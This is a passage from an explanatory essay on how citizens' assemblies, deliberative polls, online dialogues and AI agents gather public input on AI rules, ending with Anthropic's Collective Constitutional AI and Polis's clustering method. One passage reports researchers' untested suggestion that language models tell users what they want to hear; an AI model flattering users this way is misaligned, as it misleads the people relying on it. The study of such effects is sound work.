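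But the members didn't choose who taught them. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, co-funded it with the Mercator foundation, and provided its main expert. One of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example, along with Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped build. The two politicians were from the Centre party and the Greens, and neither was from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the country's largest.

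None of this proves the organisers steered the result. In the questionnaire people answered before the teaching began, 57% had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies, so members may well have arrived wanting to fund universities. A separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the process, and in the exit survey members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

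That rating is reassuring about what the members heard, but it is weak evidence about what was left out, because people rarely notice when an expert hasn't been invited. A sceptic would want the organiser's critics to choose some of the speakers, which would not be hard to arrange.

### Healthcare in Ireland, EU policy in Belgium

The Irish jury had the narrower task of advising on AI in healthcare. IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry, convened it between September and December 2024. An independent panel of experts oversaw the process. The jurors attended six online sessions, met for a weekend to work on their recommendations, and then voted.

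They passed 25. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that they wanted strong legislation and believed AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans". According to Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland*, they also asked for training for medical staff, government funding over several years, and a task force to plan for AI system failures. They voted down some ideas, including an assessment of how AI is used in mental health treatment.

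iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentions that the jury also produced a minority report. More assemblies should do this, because a drafter looking for values that nearly everyone endorses needs to know which proposals met real resistance. The EPFL AI Center lists the Swiss proposals without vote counts, so a reader can't tell a proposal that barely passed from one that everybody wanted.

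The 60 Belgians met over three weekends and wrote nine messages about a responsible and beneficial approach to AI. According to Press Club, the Brussels venue that hosted the presentation, they concluded that there is a gap between the EU's AI Act and their concerns, above all about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment.

All three groups could only make recommendations. Some critics object that assemblies like these take power away from elected politicians, but Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim "is not to replace the role of legislators". Because the groups only advise, the text of their recommendations matters more than the vote counts. Forty people are too few to estimate how many Swiss support a levy on AI providers (the margin of error would be about 15 points), but a legislator can still judge the proposal and the reasons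 for it.

### How a deliberative poll measures change

A deliberative poll needs more people, because its product is a set of percentages or averages. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe how the Stanford version works today. Polling firms recruit a sample meant to represent the population, and the organisers assign people at random either to deliberate or to join a control group. Everyone fills in the questionnaire before seeing any material. The deliberators then:

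1. read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal
2. discuss the proposals in small groups of about 5 to 12, which the organisers also fill at random
3. agree on questions for a panel of experts and hear the answers
4. fill in the questionnaire again

The control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't deliberate in between. It's needed because answers change anyway, as people read the news, misread a question, or think about something for the first time because a pollster asked.

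Goyal and colleagues show how much this matters by reanalysing two forums that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. One forum, held in 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, was about AI chatbots. In that forum, 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls completed both questionnaires, rating proposals from 0 to 10. One proposal was to let chatbots use a person's past conversations, which is very close to the question of whether a chatbot may remember a diagnosis.

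To measure how much opinions had moved around, the researchers used a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). Take two participants, Ana and Ben. If Ana likes a proposal more than Ben does before the forum and Ben likes it more than Ana afterwards, their order has reversed. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, which means:

share of pairs that reverse = (1 − τ) / 2

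| 2023 forum on AI chatbots | Deliberators | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ on the median question | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that reversed their order | 34% | 31% |
| "No opinion" answers before | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| "No opinion" answers after | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Questions on which opinions spread further apart | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

The control group, who had read no briefing and taken part in no discussion, showed nearly as much reshuffling as the deliberators, which fits Converse's finding that many people's survey answers are unstable. Deliberation added only about 3 reversals in every 100 pairs. That effect is real, since it appeared on 41 of the 44 questions, but looking only at the deliberators would have greatly overstated it.

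The "no opinion" figures are more encouraging, because people who deliberated became more likely to take a position, while the control group hardly changed. The poll can't show that these new opinions are good, but participants formed them after some thought.

The table's last row is relevant to the worry that discussion polarises people. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to become more extreme. Randomly selected groups should reduce this danger, and in the 2023 forum opinions mostly moved closer together. But in Stanford's 2022 forum with Meta, on harassment in virtual worlds, opinions spread further apart on 28 of 71 questions. Deliberation therefore doesn't automatically produce agreement, which makes agreement more informative when it does occur.

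### The National Deliberation on AI Policies

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to an actual law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event with 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67.

Participants considered proposals from an AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. It covers systems that make or help make "consequential" decisions about people, such as who gets a job or an apartment. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the law originally required companies using such a system to try to avoid discrimination, adopt a policy for managing risks, assess the system's impact and notify people before using it to make a decision about them. Participants discussed AI at work, in healthcare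 and in housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use these systems. They weren't asked about chatbots, so the event offers little guidance for writing a chatbot's constitution.

This kind of law suits a deliberative poll because it depends on distinctions that few people have had reason to consider, such as the one between companies that develop a system and companies that deploy it. Many answers to an ordinary poll would be guesses.

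The samples are small, however. For a simple random sample, the formula for the margin of error gives:

- 202 people: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 202) ≈ 6.9 points
- 52 people: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 52) ≈ 13.6 points

So if 60% of the Coloradans who took part supported a duty to notify people, support across the state could be from about 46% to 74%. That range holds only if the participants were a random sample of the state.

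A comparison with the control group is less precise still, because both groups have sampling error. If deliberators and controls both divide about evenly on a question after the event, the margin on the gap between them is:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 202 + 0.25 / 273) ≈ 9 points

For Colorado, the margin is about 18 points. Researchers can narrow these margins by using each person's earlier answers, though how much depends on how steady those answers are. A five-point shift among the national participants could still easily be chance, and researchers could detect only very large effects in the Colorado sample. The two groups of deliberators would have to be about 15 points apart before anyone could conclude that Coloradans disagree with other Americans.

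Unlike respondents to an ordinary poll, people who have spent hours in the same small group influence each other, so their answers afterwards aren't independent. Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is how similar its members' answers are.

Suppose, for example, that each group has ten members and r is 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so 202 people provide about as much information as 139 independent ones. The margin of error on their final answers grows from 6.9 to 8.3 points.

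Arnold & Porter report that Colorado has also narrowed its law since the event. Participants' considered opinions on a bill can go out of date as soon as legislators amend it.

### Why participants warm to AI

Participants in several of these events became more favourable to AI. Members of the Swiss assembly did so on average, though there was no control group. After the 2023 chatbot forum, more participants thought AI had a positive impact, especially among those who had known little about it. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, with a control group, on whether governments should use AI to place refugees, help people on welfare find work and decide on parole. Participants supported these uses more once they knew more about them, according to a summary by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab.

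People may fear AI less when they understand it, but they may also be adopting the attitudes of the people who write the briefings and answer their questions, who are mostly experts working on AI. Brodeur and colleagues found that a single positive message about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation, and a briefing could have a larger effect because it is much longer.

A control group can't settle this, because its members get neither the briefing nor the discussion. Organisers could test it by giving some groups a briefing written by AI's critics and others one written by its supporters. If both ended up with similar views, the change in opinion would look much more like learning.

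They could also have some people study the material alone. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, tried something like this with 43 people, who had to decide whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances. People working alone went deeper into the explanations and did better on the tasks, while groups got more help finding arguments for and against. The study is too small to prove much, but it suggests that discussion and information help in different ways.

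### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the industry partners.

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In the discussions, they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also liked agents that adapt to their culture, but wanted them to ask about it rather than guess from their location or language.

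These findings are useful to a drafter because she can write "ask first" down as a rule. They also fit an earlier Meta forum with about 900 participants in five countries, where, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, people felt positive about agents but wanted control over them. The findings don't show how much anyone changed their mind, since the same person could have been wary of agents without safeguards and open to agents with them all along. If the sample was split evenly between countries, each country's figures have a margin of error of about 6 points, before allowing for group effects.

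Stanford's announcements name the companies but don't state who paid. They are clearer about where the agenda came from. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the subject as questions that "the AI industry is considering" and lists better "product market fit" among the promised benefits. Meta gives the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will build agents. A participant who thought companies should wait, or who cared most about who pays when an agent empties a bank account, would have had to raise the issue herself.

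The organisers had outsiders check the briefing for balance and accuracy, including academics in India and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. This protects against slanted information, but less against slanted questions. One of the reviewers, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also advising the companies' initiative.

Governments that sponsor panels face similar criticism. In 2023, Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, assessed the European Commission's citizens' panels and called for better selection and framing of topics. Landemore would go further and keep a global assembly on AI independent of both companies and governments. Someone would still have to pay for it and choose the experts, but an assembly on the pace of AI would be easier to trust if its funder didn't profit from faster development. Letting participants add their own questions, as the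 Swiss members did in effect, would also be an improvement and would cost less.

### Who persuades whom

Confident, educated people may do most of the talking, and a mini-public could then end up repeating their opinions. Organisers are aware of this risk, so the Swiss assembly held an exercise on inequality between members, and Stanford's platform gives each speaker at most 45 seconds before moving to the next person in the queue.

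It is hard to say whether this is enough for AI, so the best evidence comes from other subjects. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2021 event in which 617 people from US colleges and universities discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 small groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups where the average statement was one point more supportive, opinions moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 scale.

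People who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of participants, also moved by about 1.2 points. This weakens the alternative explanation that people had changed their minds while reading and then said so. It still isn't proof, since nobody controlled what the groups discussed.

The average gave each statement equal weight, so someone who spoke five times counted five times, which is roughly how talkative people gain influence in real life. The effect was stronger when speakers justified their views, while new information made no detectable difference. Deliberative theorists would like the finding on justification, but speakers could earn a high justification rating by giving "examples or anecdotes". A vivid story about a relative's rejected loan would have scored well even if it wasn't typical.

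In a deliberative poll with hundreds of small groups, a persuasive speaker in one group may be offset by another elsewhere. An assembly doesn't have this protection. If one member of an eight-person group writes most of a proposal on AI levies, the 32 members outside the group can amend it or vote it down, but there is no second assembly to compare with, so nobody can see what would have happened without her. Running two or three assemblies on the same question and comparing their recommendations would be the best test of how much the results depend on who takes part, though it would be expensive.

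### Whose opinion it is afterwards

Stanford's lab says that informed opinion can give companies "durable steers" on AI agents. To find out whether those opinions last, researchers would have to question the participants again months later. Outside AI, the best-known follow-up is of *America in One Room*, a 2019 event where more than 500 US voters discussed five national issues. About a year later, Fishkin and colleagues found that the participants still differed from the control group in how they voted, which they attribute to greater political engagement. This finding is good evidence that a weekend of discussion can have lasting effects, but less direct evidence that people's opinions on each policy stay the same.

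AI is a harder case because the technology keeps changing. Participants who were wary of letting agents handle money in November 2025 were judging the agents of that time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent UK assembly on AI, which could return to the same questions as the technology improves. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

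If deliberation works, participants who initially resembled the public end up knowing more than it does. A legislator who follows their advice may then pass a law that makes sense to them but that her voters hate. Critics conclude that deliberation shows the views of a hypothetical, better-informed public rather than the real one.

One reply is to have the whole public deliberate. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses Deliberation Day, a proposal by Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin for the country to do this in small groups shortly before a national election. No country has done so, and the cost is one reason for the interest in online deliberation. A more modest reply is that considered opinion is meant to be closer to advice than to a forecast of the next poll. The advice comes from people who resemble the public and have learned something about the issue, and the public can read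 their reasons and reject them.

Whether raw or considered opinion is more useful depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot that remembers customers' illnesses will upset them next month should ask for raw opinion, since that is what the customers will have. For a rule meant to last, considered opinion is usually the better guide, especially on technical points where many people would otherwise be guessing. However, it does not show what the wider public supports. Most of the 40 members backed a levy after two weekends of study, but it would be inaccurate to report that "the Swiss want a levy."

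AI may offer a way to test whether considered opinion shows what people would think if they knew more. Many people who have never used an agent will soon use one every day. If the idea is right, their views should gradually move towards those the deliberators reached in 2025. The chatbot forum hints at this, since the views of users and non-users of AI became more alike after it. A pollster could put the forum's questions to new users now and again after a year, and do the same with a group who still don't use agents. If the new users moved away from the deliberators' views, the forum's briefings would deserve a much closer look.

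## Online deliberation and AI agents that speak for participants

The organisers of the Swiss assembly sent 7,000 letters to find 40 people who could spare two weekends. In-person deliberation is slow and limited to small numbers because only one person in a group can talk at a time, and someone has to run every group and read what it produces. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI can take over much of this work, such as prompting people to reflect and summarising thousands of contributions. Each extra participant would then cost little.

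Organisers can expand deliberation in three ways. They can move it online, which mainly changes who is heard. They can use software to select or summarise what people write, which changes how answers are read and combined. Or they can give each person an AI agent that joins the discussion for them. The agent affects nearly every step from the person's opinion to the final rule, because it interviews the person, puts their views into words and bargains with other agents over the result.

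### Sixteen people per country

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes about how AI should develop. The organisation recruits people through the survey platform Prolific and holds the sessions on Remesh, a website for large group discussions.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes how to run such a session. Organisers write a guide that explains the issue and asks questions about it, and a moderator can add questions when participants raise something unexpected. Participants type answers in their own words and vote on a few of the others' answers. Someone who thinks no chatbot should ever store a diagnosis can say so even if no pollster thought of it. But participants don't spend a weekend arguing in small groups and questioning experts, so they have much less chance to reconsider their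 views.

An online deliberation can produce too many opinions for each participant to vote on all of them. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) analysed a Remesh discussion in which 307 people produced 306 opinions, or about 94,000 possible votes. Remesh collects a small share of these votes and uses a model to predict the rest from the wording of the opinions and the pattern of votes cast. A result such as "60% agree" may therefore be based mostly on predicted votes.

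Round 9 of the Global Dialogues had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The Collective Intelligence Project itself describes it as "not a nationally representative opinion poll". Participants needed reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35.

To track how far each round is from the world's population, the organisation uses a score that it explains in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index*:

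score = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p is a group's share of the sample and q is its share of the population. Suppose 40% of adults are under 35 and only age matters. The score is then 1 − ½ × (0.27 + 0.27) = 0.73, so older people would have to replace 27% of the sample. The Global Dialogues score 0.99 on gender alone and average 0.34 on combinations of country, gender and age. About two-thirds of the sample would have to change to match the population on those combinations, though no sample of 1,000 could cover all of them.

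The Collective Intelligence Project points out that the World Values Survey scores only 0.20 on the same combinations, even though it has 58 times as many participants. This comparison is a little unfair, because the World Values Survey aims to represent each country separately, and researchers can reweight it to get a world figure. The index also can't show whether people who take paid online surveys see AI differently from others of the same age and country.

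In Round 9, which asked about AI in democracy, only 9.5% of respondents would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, and 26.6% would let one represent their arguments. About half wanted AI to help them understand community issues so they could decide for themselves. The sample was young and online, and probably keener on AI than the world as a whole, so the worldwide share comfortable with sending an AI to a meeting may be even lower.

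The same skew makes enthusiastic results harder to believe. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, wrote that "the global public are surprisingly open to digital intimacy", citing the nearly one in five participants who found a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. The data support that claim only for the participants.

### Choosing a few opinions from hundreds

A legislator won't read 306 opinions, and participants can't read them all during a session, so software picks a few. The rule it uses to pick them can determine whose views the legislator sees.

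Suppose 100 people discuss whether a chatbot may remember users' illnesses. Sixty approve of three similar statements in favour of memory, and the other 40 approve of "never store health details". Half of each group also approves of a fifth statement, "let users delete what they like". The software has to pick three of these five statements.

- **Engagement** means picking the statements with the most approvals. Here those are the three in favour of memory, and 40 people find nothing they agree with.
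- **Bridging** means ranking each statement by its approval in the camp that likes it least. The statement about deletion comes first. Group-aware consensus, used on the platform Polis, has a similar aim.
- **Diversity** means picking statements so that every unselected one got votes similar to those of at least one selected one.
- **Justified representation** is a guarantee for large groups. If software picks k statements for n people, any n/k people who all approve of some statement must include at least one who approves of something selected. Here n/k is about 33, so the software can't ignore the 40.

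Hafid and colleagues compared these rules with random selection on six questions about protest, each answered by between 105 and 307 Americans. They counted anyone who approved of none of the selected opinions as unrepresented. On the two controversial questions, selecting by engagement did no better than random selection and sometimes worse. Popular opinions tend to resemble each other, so the second and third picks mostly please people who already approved of the first.

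Rules based on justified representation generally left the fewest people out when the software could pick only two or three opinions. The best was a new version by Hafid and colleagues that also spreads people evenly across the selected opinions and avoids near-duplicates. Bridging did best at finding an opinion that every political group could accept, but it requires data on each person's politics. When the software could pick more opinions, the diversity rule sometimes represented more people than the simpler representation rules.

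The evidence against engagement is useful because many organisers would count approvals by default. But the test covered only two controversial questions, and most of the votes were Remesh's predictions. Hafid and colleagues repeated it with complete votes from a British study and got similar results, though each group in that study had only five members and five opinions, so the software had little to choose from.

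A drafter who wants one rule that both camps can accept should probably use bridging. If she wants a list of the objections she has to address in her rule, justified representation is safer.

### What summaries leave out

A summary replaces people's own words, which selection at least keeps. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every act of compression "determines what becomes visible" and "what disappears". She wants readers to be able to trace a summary back to the original comments, and commenters to be able to contest it.

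Her argument is hard to dispute, because one page about 1,000 comments must omit something. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries by 18 language models omit some opinions more than others. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and indicated whether they thought it differed from most people's. A separate model then scored how well the summaries captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

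Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower with every summarising model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by 0.002 at most, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. But the gaps are small, and the scoring model's scores matched people's own only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.48.

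Few of the people who felt outnumbered had written unusual things. They often wrote fairly common things in a hesitant way. One person described AI as a "judgement-free space" to talk about PTSD, which is a common theme, but felt alone. Another used AI to ferment kombucha, which is rare, but didn't feel unusual. Leaving out the first person would matter much more for a rule about health data, and a check for unusual content would not prevent it.

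One remedy is to link to the original comments. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises public comments to city councils and cites the originals. Among 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%, but their belief that speakers influence the council barely changed. The result shows that people found the summaries reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the summaries were complete.

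### Sending an agent instead

Few people in the Global Dialogues wanted an AI to take their place, but most had presumably never tried it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 746 Americans did. All the researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, which develops AI models.

Participants divided a budget among four priorities on an AI topic. For privacy, the options were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, using less data and giving people ownership of their data. Each person went through three processes in random order:

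- **Direct discussion:** the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself. This was the baseline.

In final ratings from 1 to 10, direct discussion averaged 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap.

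The 68% is the most favourable of three possible figures. Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction in three ways, and dividing their published effects (in standard deviations) gives quite different answers:

| Measure | Agents above baseline | Direct discussion above baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
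| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Agents still did better than the baseline on every measure. But "direct" discussion involved no other humans, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants were evenly split when Anthis and colleagues asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other people.

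### Wordy and stubborn agents

In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions, the agents represented simulated people. Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how closely the group's final budget matched what each person wanted, using the same arithmetic as the representativeness index. If a person wants a 40–30–20–10 split and the group settles on four equal shares, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the match is 80%.

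Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. In a repeat with only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion brought the final budget on average 6.2 points closer to the person's wishes, compared with the budgets of groups that the person had no part in. Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points to this effect, and using the least cooperative setting instead of the most cooperative added about 3.1, each roughly half the effect of being represented at all.

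People who know that stubborn, long-winded agents have an advantage will ask for them. Participants with less cooperative agents liked the agent process more, and one participant complained that their own agent "was steamrolled". If everyone asked for a stubborn, long-winded agent, the advantages might cancel out, but otherwise people who kept the default settings would be at a disadvantage. Confident speakers cause a similar problem in citizens' assemblies. Organisers could limit the length of agents' messages and rotate the speaking order, but stubbornness is much harder to limit.

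### Agents that work while their users are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents deliberate without their users present. The name refers to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements a group can agree on. As of their May 2026 report, the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues examined how well the site represents people, combines their views and lets them correct mistakes.

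**Representation.** An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins new discussions when it judges its notes sufficient. Opinions written from these notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The agents most likely filled gaps in their notes with the underlying model's usual view. But only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and users who chose to be interviewed may have had more distinctive views.

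Agents with similar views are a wider problem. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviewed 1,320 five-agent discussions of topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents were as polite and well reasoned as people, but their starting views were about a third as diverse. People's views moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' views stayed about as far apart or drifted slightly further. In a small pilot, giving agents personas based on real assembly members' answers made their views more diverse than the humans', but their policy preferences still didn't converge as people's did. The models tested are now about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

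**Aggregation.** Habermolt's agents write candidate statements and rank them. The site then chooses a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the statement that would beat every other head-to-head, if there is one. Low and colleagues compared the winners with statements produced in nine other ways, using two language models as judges. They found a trade-off between statements that agents recognise as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on. For example, nearly everyone can accept "chatbots should respect privacy", but some of them will reject "chatbots must ask before storing a diagnosis".

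A trade-off between specificity and support is plausible, but its size is unclear because the judges disagreed. Statements a model wrote when told to be specific were the easiest to act on. One judge rated them as representing people better than a standard summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did in 87%. If the second judge is right, a drafter could write specific rules without losing much support.

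Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may not have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they approved. Correcting an agent's notes affects only its future opinions, so the more active an agent has been, the more old errors its user has to find and fix by hand.

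Low and colleagues cite a stricter test of representation, which Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this test, the group should reach the same outcome with the agent as it would have with the person. Neither the experiment on pluralistic agents nor the analysis of Habermolt tested this with real people. Organisers could do so by running the same discussion twice, once with the people and once with their agents. Until someone does, a company that counts agents' votes as public input is assuming that the people would have reached the same outcome.

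### Whether a conversation with AI changes the opinion

An agent that interviews someone about a policy may influence their view of it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how six language models affect opinions by having 4,088 Americans talk to one of them. The study used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including several on whether chatbots may use a person's past conversations. About a quarter of participants formed a control group and chatted about travel instead.

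Among those who discussed the proposals, 44% reported that the conversation had changed their views. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change for each proposal with the change in the deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The control group showed no such pattern, so the cause was probably discussing the issue rather than using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

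This is good evidence that chatbots don't push people in arbitrary directions, but it doesn't establish that the new opinions are better. Experts help to prepare the briefings for deliberative polls, and language models learn from a lot of expert writing, so both may simply move people towards what experts think. If a briefing was slanted, a model that moved people the same way would look just as good. The match is also a tendency across many proposals, and on some the chatbots and the polls moved people in opposite directions.

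The chats hardly changed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because models tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. The result also fits the argument in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* that people need to deliberate with others who hold different views, and that exposure to other people's deliberation does much less.

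An AI's influence on participants makes it harder to measure what they think, even if the influence is good. Someone who talks to an AI before giving an opinion no longer has a purely raw opinion, but hasn't heard other citizens either. In the experiment on pluralistic agents, participants' own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 points after an agent had spoken for them, and by 15.4 points after direct discussion. Some of this change was probably ordinary inconsistency, but how much is unknown because no control group answered twice without an agent or a discussion in between.

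Organisers can deal with much of this by asking for people's opinions before the conversation starts and publishing both sets of answers. Using several models would help less. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's views, so comparing the models would not reveal a bias they share.

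## How public votes were turned into a chatbot's constitution

Polls, assemblies and online dialogues produce findings that someone else has to turn into rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project instead asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the rules with the broadest support. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The model is long out of date, but the researchers published nearly every choice they made, including some they regretted, so readers can trace how the votes shaped the model.

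In 2023, Anthropic trained Claude on a constitution that its employees had put together, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company acknowledged in an October post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. The Collective Intelligence Project had started a series of "Alignment Assemblies" that year to find out how the public could shape AI, according to its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

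### Who voted, and on what

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but it couldn't match them by race. The researchers also wanted people who knew something about generative AI, because participants in their pilots had been confused or submitted spam. They asked candidates which topics they had recently discussed with friends or family and which they had read news articles about. The researchers invited people who had both discussed generative AI and read about it, according to the paper's appendix and Anthropic's post, though the paper's main text implies that either was enough.

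Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required people to have both read about generative AI and talked about it in the past month, which is a much stricter test. It probably excluded many more people than the 42% who hadn't heard of ChatGPT, and anyone who avoided the subject would have had no vote.

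Participants saw one short rule at a time and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". After 30 votes they could add rules of their own. The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements as examples, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions on its own, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and cut them to 275. Its moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too garbled to understand, but rewrote statements where they could. They also removed anything that training on a constitution couldn't achieve. This training teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, but it can't give the model new abilities or change how the company acts, so the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" and a demand that the AI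 keep up with current events.

Huang and colleagues give no breakdown of the 852 missing statements, so we can't easily tell how many were duplicates and how many were awkward requests. Whether a chatbot should report crimes or remember what users tell it is a question about values, even if the answer depends on software outside the model. If someone had written "never store what I say about my health", the moderators could well have removed it as a request to change the product. The closest principle in the final constitution, "Choose the response that least invades privacy", doesn't settle whether a chatbot may bring up a user's diagnosis a month later.

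### How Polis finds opinion groups

The voting took place on Polis, an open-source website that governments, journalists and researchers have used to map opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how its software processes the votes:

1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0.
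2. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote of the people who have.
3. It condenses the table into a flat map by principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
4. It sorts the people on the map into groups by k-means clustering. This method places a few centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its people and repeats. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

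The software uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements. In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis for a national discussion on how to regulate Uber. After cleaning, the data covered 1,238 people and 98 statements. The map split people into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both sides broadly agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. A fixed questionnaire about Uber could easily have missed this agreement.

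In Taiwan the groups matched a well-known conflict, since the organisers had invited both taxi drivers and Uber drivers. Polis also found two groups among Anthropic's participants, but this is weak evidence of a real divide because Polis always divides people into at least two groups, even when they agree about almost everything.

The two groups' published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants. The group sizes probably include participants the researchers later removed as invalid, because Anthropic's post describes its version of the chart as raw data from before that removal. Both accounts also give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would be an average of about 38. Any calculation from these numbers is therefore approximate.

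Even at 38 votes each, participants voted on only about a seventh of the 275 statements, and Polis filled in the missing votes with averages. So it may have assigned people near the border between the groups to one or the other by chance.

### Multiplying agreement across groups

For each statement, Polis calculates group-aware consensus by multiplying together the share of each opinion group that agrees. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

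group-aware consensus = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

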